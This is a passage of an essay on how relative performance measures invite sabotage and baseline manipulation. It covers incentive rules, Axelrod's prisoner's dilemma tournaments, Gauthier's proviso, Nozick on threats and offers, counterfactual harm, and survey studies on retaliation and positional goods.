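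Where the organiser can detect sabotage, penalising it works better than cutting the prize. Halving the prize reduces sabotage but also halves effort, whereas a penalty for sabotage does not affect effort. If the chance of detection is 10%, the fine has to be ten times what the sabotage was worth in order to deter it.

The harshest penalty many organisers can impose on a cheat is taking away the prize. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a theoretical study which found that giving the forfeited prize to another contestant strengthens deterrence, because an honest contestant may then inherit the prize and would lose that chance by cheating. But contestants can then gain by accusing one another falsely. Whoever defines the offence can also abuse that power, as Burma's military did when it presented the detention of the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi as a punishment.

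An organiser can also make sabotage harder. The economist Edward Lazear suggested placing contestants in different locations. Hiding interim results prevents contestants from identifying the leader, and in a laboratory test it increased effort in the early rounds. It works less well in repeated contests, because everyone knows who won last time. Firms would struggle to screen out people who are prone to envy, because applicants have no reason to reveal it.

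Smaller prizes can increase sabotage if contestants see them as stingy. In one laboratory contest, participants sabotaged each other more when the organiser had chosen low prizes than when the rules had imposed the same prizes. Abolishing the prizes may not end sabotage if people still learn how they rank. None of these measures prevents a manager from holding back sales to get an easier target.

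### The rules compared

Experimenters have tested yardstick competition, penalties and prize sizes on people, and AI researchers have tested difference rewards in simulations. Nobody in the work described here has tested the split tournament, or whether absolute selection or weights on others' payoffs make AI agents less spiteful. The case for these three rests on argument and arithmetic.

| Rule | Harm to the comparison group | Moving the baseline | Score rises while the level falls | Support |
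|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price from other firms' costs | Not prevented | Prevented unless firms collude | Not prevented | Theory, laboratory tests, use by regulators |
| Split tournament | Prevented unless outsiders merge the rankings | Prevented if matches are separate | Not prevented | Argument |
| Fixed counterfactual | No longer improves the comparison | Prevented if the estimate is independent | Possible if the estimate falls too | Proofs about incentives |
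| Difference reward | Penalised | Depends on the default action | Possible through outside causes | Proofs and simulations |
| Absolute selection | Prevented if the mark is fixed | No baseline to move | Prevented | Argument for AI; an experiment on piece rates for people |
| Weight on others' payoffs | Prevented if the weights match | Not prevented | Prevented only if the relative term cancels | Argument and arithmetic |
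| Absolute floor | Limited if the floor covers everyone | Not prevented | Prevented below the floor | Theory |
| Penalties and smaller prizes | Reduced | Not prevented | Not prevented | Theory, laboratory tests, sport |

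## Explaining the rules in ordinary moral terms

People who have never seen the algebra behind these rules already know most of the ideas from school, games and work. A shop manager does not need to calculate a difference reward to see what is wrong with luring away the other shop's best assistant and giving him nothing to do. Three plain statements cover the three ways in which relative measures fail:

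- Do not get ahead by holding others back. A student ignores this if she hides the library's only copy of a set book before an exam that her teacher marks on a curve. She knows no more than before, but her grade rises because her classmates know less.
- Do not choose or spoil the standard you are judged by. A pupil whose sports teacher grades him on improvement might walk round the track in September, so that an ordinary run in June looks like great progress.
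- Do not call a thing good because it is no worse than the rest. A restaurant owner might answer a complaint about mice by pointing out that every kitchen in the street has them. His customers are just as likely to fall ill.

These statements are easier to remember than the technical rules, but each leaves something out:

| Plain statement | Technical rule | What the plain version leaves out |
|---|---|---|
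| Do not get ahead by holding others back | A person's score should not rise because she lowered other people's results | Fair competition can lower other people's results too |
| Do not choose or spoil the standard you are judged by | The baseline should be the same whatever she does | Honest work can also move a standard |
| Do not call a thing good because it is no worse than the rest | A good comparison should not hide a bad absolute level | The least bad option may still be the right choice |

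A salesperson who sells all she can may lead the company to raise her target for next year. She has moved the standard, but only by doing what the company wanted. Under the ratcheting scheme described earlier, she would have earned less this way than by deliberately missing her first target. The advice about standards therefore applies at least as much to the company, which should not set targets that leave people worse off for working honestly.

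Comparisons also have proper uses. A surgeon choosing between an operation that kills 10% of patients and one that kills 15% should choose the first, but that doesn't make it safe. An inspector who closes only one of the twenty restaurants on a street when all of them have mice treats its owner unfairly, even though the closure protects diners. The mistake is to treat a comparison as an absolute measure, as people do when they praise equality achieved only by making some people worse off, or call a dangerous AI model safe because it adds little to the existing risk.

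### Envy in repeated games

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) gives four pieces of advice to people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the first is "Don't be envious." In his version, each player gets 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

A player can finish ahead only by defecting more often than her partner. If two players cooperate for ten rounds, each gets 30 points. If one of them defects in the first round and both defect from then on, she gets 14 and her partner gets 9. She finishes 5 points ahead, but with less than half the 30 she would have had if both had cooperated.

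Axelrod often had pairs of students play several dozen rounds in class. He told them to collect points as if each were worth a dollar, and not to mind whether their partner had slightly more or less. The instructions did not work, because the students wanted to know how well they were doing and had only their partner's score to compare with their own. Sooner or later one student defected to get ahead, the other defected to avoid falling behind, and both did badly. This is a teacher's recollection and not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that telling people to ignore a comparison is not enough if it is the only one they can see.

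He proposed instead comparing your score with what someone else could have scored in your place with the same partner. Hurting the partner improves your result on this measure only if it also earns you more points.

The advice came from two computer tournaments. Game theorists submitted 14 programs to the first, and Axelrod added one that chose at random. The second had 62 entries. Tit for Tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It never defects more often than its partner, so it cannot outscore anyone in a single match. It won because programs were ranked by total points and it got many of its partners to cooperate.

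*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015) points out that Tit for Tat's success depended on which other programs took part. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran about 45,600 tournaments with different selections from 195 strategies, some with random mistakes or matches of uncertain length. Earlier tournament winners no longer ranked among the best, and no strategy did well everywhere.

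Glynatsi and colleagues changed the advice to "be a little envious". In one illustrative tournament, the winner defected against a cooperating partner in 19% of rounds, and partners did the same to it in 7%. But the zero-determinant strategies, which include the extortioners described earlier, typically did badly. Occasional exploitation can help a strategy win, but the tournaments give little reason to try to beat every partner.

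A player can also refuse to fall behind without trying to get ahead. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) reports a supercomputer search for strategies that cooperate with their own kind but never let an opponent do better over the long run. It singles out one, CAPRI, because people can describe it in plain language. A CAPRI player cooperates as long as both sides do, accepts punishment after defecting by mistake, punishes an opponent's defection once, resumes cooperating when either side makes a peaceful move, and otherwise defects.

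These rules are all advice about self-interest, and they stop working when the players are unlikely to meet again. A tourist who will never return to a shop, for example, needs some other reason not to cheat its owner. If each round counts for only 30% as much as the one before, constant cooperation earns 4.3 points against Tit for Tat, while constant defection earns 5.4.

### Gauthier's proviso and fair bargaining

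In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that morality consists of the terms that rational, self-interested people would accept in a bargain over the gains from cooperating. What each person gets from a bargain depends partly on what she would have without it, so she can improve her share by making the other person's alternative worse.

Suppose two farmers can earn 100 between them by sharing an irrigation ditch, or 20 each by working alone. Cooperation gains them 60, and if they divide the gain equally, each ends up with 50. Now suppose that one of them first wrecks the other's well, so that he would earn nothing alone:

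| | What she would earn alone | What he would earn alone | Gain from cooperating | Her share | His share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wells work | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| She wrecks his well | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

The division looks fair in both rows because the two farmers split the gain equally. But in the second row she has taken 10 from him by lowering his starting point.

Gauthier therefore needed a rule that applies before any bargaining starts. His proviso forbids people from improving their own position by making someone else's worse. He adapted it from Robert Nozick, who had adapted John Locke's condition that anyone who takes land must leave enough, and as good, for others. Gauthier measures "worse" against how the other person would have fared without you. Holding a man's head under water worsens his position, but failing to rescue him from drowning does not, because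 he would still have drowned if you had been absent. Many people would condemn both, so the proviso covers only part of ordinary morality.

Gauthier illustrated the need for the rule with a story about masters and slaves. The masters notice that whips and guards are expensive, and offer to free the slaves in return for continued service. Both sides gain compared with slavery. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to keep serving, because they agreed only to escape coercion. Gauthier concluded that rational people will reliably keep a bargain only if nobody used force or fraud beforehand to gain a better position. He was arguing against the economist James Buchanan, who took whatever people could seize and defend as the starting point for bargaining.

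Critics doubt that self-interest alone can support the proviso. If the masters could easily go back to using whips, the freed slaves might do best to keep serving, and the masters would have little reason to give up their advantage. But someone who accepts that people should not profit from harming each other can use the proviso without accepting Gauthier's derivation of it.

### Threats, offers and the choice of baseline

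In *Coercion* (1969), Nozick argued that a threat would make the recipient worse off than in the normal and expected course of events, while an offer would make him better off. "Expected" can mean what is likely to happen or what morality requires, and the two sometimes differ. Nozick's example is a slave owner who beats his slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with the usual beating, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave.

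A landlord's proposal shows the same ambiguity. If the heating works and he says he will turn it off unless the tenant pays an extra £50, this is clearly a threat. If the boiler has been broken for a year and he says he will mend it for £50, this seems to be an offer. But if the lease already entitles the tenant to heating, he is threatening to withhold something he owes.

Nozick tentatively suggested that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the baseline without beatings, so the owner's proposal counts as a threat. If only the likely course of events counted, people could turn threats into offers by first behaving badly for long enough. For example, the landlord could break the boiler in October and charge for repairing it in November, which the rule against spoiling the standard forbids.

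### "Someone else would have done it"

Definitions of harm also need a baseline. Under the most widely accepted definition, which philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off overall without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), turned this into a formula that automated systems could use. The formula measures how much better off the person would have been under a chosen default action, such as giving no treatment. It counts only the cases in which the person would have been better off, so benefits to some people cannot cancel out harm to others.

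The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%.

| | Patients who recover | Recover, but would have died untreated | Die, but would have recovered untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | – | – |
| First treatment | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Second treatment | 80% | 40% | 10% |

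The two treatments have the same recovery rate, but doctors favour the first because it never kills anyone who would have lived without treatment. A system that scores treatments only by recovery rate would rate them equally. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for harm, so that the system would also choose the first.

This definition of harm has trouble with cases that philosophers call preemption. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice had not. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so the definition implies that Alice did not harm him, even though she clearly did.

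Richens and colleagues reply that we can ask what Alice did to Bob directly, leaving aside her effect on Eve. Eve actually stole nothing, because Alice stole the clubs first. We therefore imagine that Alice leaves Bob alone and Eve still steals nothing. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice's direct harm is their full value. If we instead let Eve react as she would have, Bob loses his clubs either way, and the total harm is zero.

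Direct harm is not always the right thing to measure. In another example, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In a third, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two cases have the same causal structure, since Alice's act prevents something worse in both. But most people would say that she harmed Bob by stealing from him, while some philosophers deny that she harmed him by shooting him.

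Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice fired to prevent the torture. This gives the expected answers, but the formula does not determine which measure to use, so someone has to choose by considering Alice's reasons. The paper accepts that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer until we specify which kind of harm we mean.

"Someone else would have done it" is a claim about total harm. Even if it is true, Bob can still demand his clubs back from Alice. Anyone can also say it, and it is hard to check. If it excused Alice, it would also excuse Eve, since each could point to the other, and nobody would count as having harmed Bob even though he lost his clubs. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

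The excuse is stronger when the person who acts produces a better outcome than her replacement would. Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, hears of a job developing them. If he refuses it, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and work faster. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams objected that this ignores George's own commitments, and philosophers still disagree about the case. Alice can't use this stronger excuse, since Bob gained nothing from her getting there before Eve.

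The difference reward also handles preemption badly. If a supermarket would have hired away the other shop's assistant a day later, total sales would have fallen whatever the manager did. Her difference reward for luring him away is then close to zero, although it correctly penalised her when nobody else wanted him. A designer could restore the penalty by calculating her reward as if the supermarket would have hired nobody, but this would also penalise someone who does a small harm to prevent a larger one.

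### Fair races and damaging truths

A sprinter who wins a fair race leaves the runner-up worse off than if she had stayed at home, because he would have won. Taken literally, Gauthier's baseline seems to count against her. She has done nothing wrong, because her running changed his place, which is a relative measure, but not his time, which is an absolute one, whereas tripping him would have changed both.

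This test fails in tennis and chess because a good move is meant to make the opponent's next one harder, so we have to ask what the players agreed to and what the game is for. For example, hitting a serve the opponent cannot reach is part of tennis, but loosening his racket strings is not.

Business competition can lower a rival's absolute results without any wrongdoing. A baker who makes better bread lowers sales at the bakery next door. She gains by offering customers something they prefer, whereas cutting off the other bakery's electricity would leave them with less choice. If the two bakers instead agree never to take each other's customers, neither lowers the other's sales, but they can overcharge the whole town. Axelrod makes the same point about cooperation in general, which harms the public when it helps firms fix prices.

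Publishing a true fact can also damage a rival. Suppose a butcher reports that the shop across the road is overcharging its customers because its scales are faulty. He may be doing it only for the extra trade, like the companies that published damaging information about the firms in their chief executives' comparison groups. The customers still benefit, and the other butcher loses only money he should not have been making.

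Publishing details of his rival's divorce would be different, because customers have no need to know them. He could also mislead people with true facts, for example by reporting his rival's faulty scales while hiding the same fault in his own. It helps to ask whether the audience would want the information if it came from someone with nothing to gain.

### Punishment and retaliation

The plain statement about holding others back does not rule out punishing a wrongdoer, even though punishment deliberately makes him worse off. A punisher who wants to end the wrongdoing has a reason to stop punishing once it ends, whereas a saboteur has a reason to continue for as long as sabotage keeps her ahead. Axelrod advises returning defection as well as cooperation. He warned that punishing a defection more than once risks an escalating feud, and that punishing less invites exploitation. A more forgiving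 program, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won his first tournament, but when someone entered it in the second, it finished outside the top third because other programs exploited it.

Many people accept some retaliation at work. Charness and Levine, in *When Is Employee Retaliation Acceptable at Work?* (2010), surveyed nearly 900 people in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2002, most of them on commuter trains. In one scenario, a manager tells a woman that he will fire her unless she sleeps with him, and she resigns. He later needs a missing file, and her friend Bob knows where it is. Respondents rated Bob's behaviour from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable):

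| Bob's behaviour | Estimated rating when replacing the file takes hours |
|---|---|
| Does not tell the manager where the file is | 3.5 |
| Denies knowing where it is | 3.8 |
| Hides the file | 4.5 |

Whether the manager needed hours or weeks to replace the file made no significant difference. Respondents seem to have cared more about what Bob did than about how much damage it caused.

In another scenario, respondents imagined that their boss had unfairly given part of their bonus to a friend and now wanted advice on two marketing plans. When they had to recommend one, 49% chose the plan that would make another division look good instead of the boss. When they could also ignore his e-mail, 34% recommended that plan and 25% ignored him, so the share who punished him rose to 59%.

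The survey measured attitudes, not behaviour, and the Bay Area is more liberal than most of the United States. The comparison between scenarios is more reliable than the overall level of acceptance, because a general tendency to approve or disapprove would affect the answers to every scenario. The survey also concerned retaliation against a bad boss, and people might be much less tolerant of someone who hid a file to win a promotion.

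The preference for harm by omission matters when explaining relative measures, because an employee who hears "do not hold others back" may think of hiding a file but not of keeping quiet about where it is, although both lower a rival's results. But she does not owe her rivals every kind of help. Richens and colleagues distinguish harming someone from not helping them by changing the default action. Alice does not harm Bob by deciding not to give him a set of golf clubs, unless she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for them. A manager who wants staff to share information should therefore say which information they owe each other.

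An earlier working paper from the same project found that people also care about waste. In *Sabotage! Survey Evidence on When it is Acceptable*, Charness and Levine (2004) described a plumber whose customer refuses to pay the full bill for good work. Respondents rated the plumber's possible responses, with higher numbers meaning less acceptable. Dropping nails down the pipe to cause $100 of damage averaged about 5.5, scratching the customer's car 5.7, and scratching it a week later 6.0. Keeping a $100 bill that he found averaged 4.9. The customer lost about the same amount in each case, but when the plumber kept the money, he could still use it.

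### Goods whose value depends on rank

Some goods are valuable mainly because other people have less of them. Economists call these positional goods, a term Fred Hirsch introduced in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). One person in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better and everyone's feet hurt. Telling her to think only about her own height doesn't help, because her view depends on how tall everyone else is.

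Suppose ten equally good candidates apply for one job, and each can pay £500 for interview coaching that improves her answers but not her work. A candidate improves her chances if she alone is coached. If all ten pay, each still has a 10% chance, and together they have spent £5,000 for nothing. None of them has sabotaged anyone, but a candidate who skipped the coaching while the others paid for it would lower her own chances. The employer could help them all by using a test that coaching does not affect.

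Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked 257 students, teachers and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health how much they cared about position. One question offered two worlds with the same prices:

| | Your income | Other people's income |
|---|---|---|
| First world | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Second world | $100,000 | $200,000 |

About half of the respondents chose to earn more than others, even though it meant earning half of what they could have. They cared most about their relative position when asked about attractiveness or praise from a supervisor, and least when asked about holiday time.

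The respondents came from one school and gave up no real money. Both worlds were unequal, so the answers do not show whether respondents wanted to be ahead or disliked being behind. Despite the instruction about prices, some may have thought that a low relative income would keep them from getting a good house or a place at a good school.

Later surveys confirmed that many people care about both absolute and relative income, but their results differed on holidays and leisure. In 2005, Francisco Alpizar, Fredrik Carlsson and Olof Johansson-Stenman found in Costa Rica that relative position mattered even for holidays and insurance, and that the absolute level mattered even for cars and houses. Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, with Peter Martinsson, used a representative sample in Sweden for *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?* (2007). On average, people there cared a great deal about their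 relative position in income and cars, and much less about it in leisure and car safety.

Rank can matter to people, but a group cannot raise everyone's rank at once. An explanation that instead dismisses all concern for rank as envy will strike many listeners as wrong.

### Whether plain wording changes behaviour

No published study appears to have tested these three statements, or similar explanations of relative measures, on an audience, but a few experiments suggest how people might respond. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's laboratory contests, participants did less damage when the instructions called it "sabotage", so naming an act plainly may discourage it.

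People may also object to some unfair advantages more than others. In *Lying, Spying, Sabotaging* (Chlaß and Riener, 2015), participants competing with an opponent for a single prize could choose fair rules, or unfair rules that let them spy on the opponent, sabotage his choice or fabricate it. Participants showed significant altruism when the unfair rules allowed sabotage or fabrication, but not when they allowed spying. If that pattern is general, listeners will accept the advice against holding others back more readily than a broader ban on unfair advantages.

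Evidence is mixed on whether people accept comparisons as excuses. Charness and Levine described a worker who hands out 1,000 game cards for a music company and keeps three that win a free CD. Respondents rated this 5.5 on the same seven-point scale. The rating barely changed when the scenario added that the other card distributors did the same, so respondents did not accept "everyone does it" as a justification. But they were slightly more lenient when the batch contained 300 winning cards instead of 30, because the same three cards were a smaller share of the winning ones.

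A clear explanation could also backfire. In Abeler and colleagues' online task, simplifying a ratcheting scheme led people to hold back more. Explaining exactly how a baseline can move may likewise teach some listeners how to move it, so it is safer to fix the baseline before explaining it.
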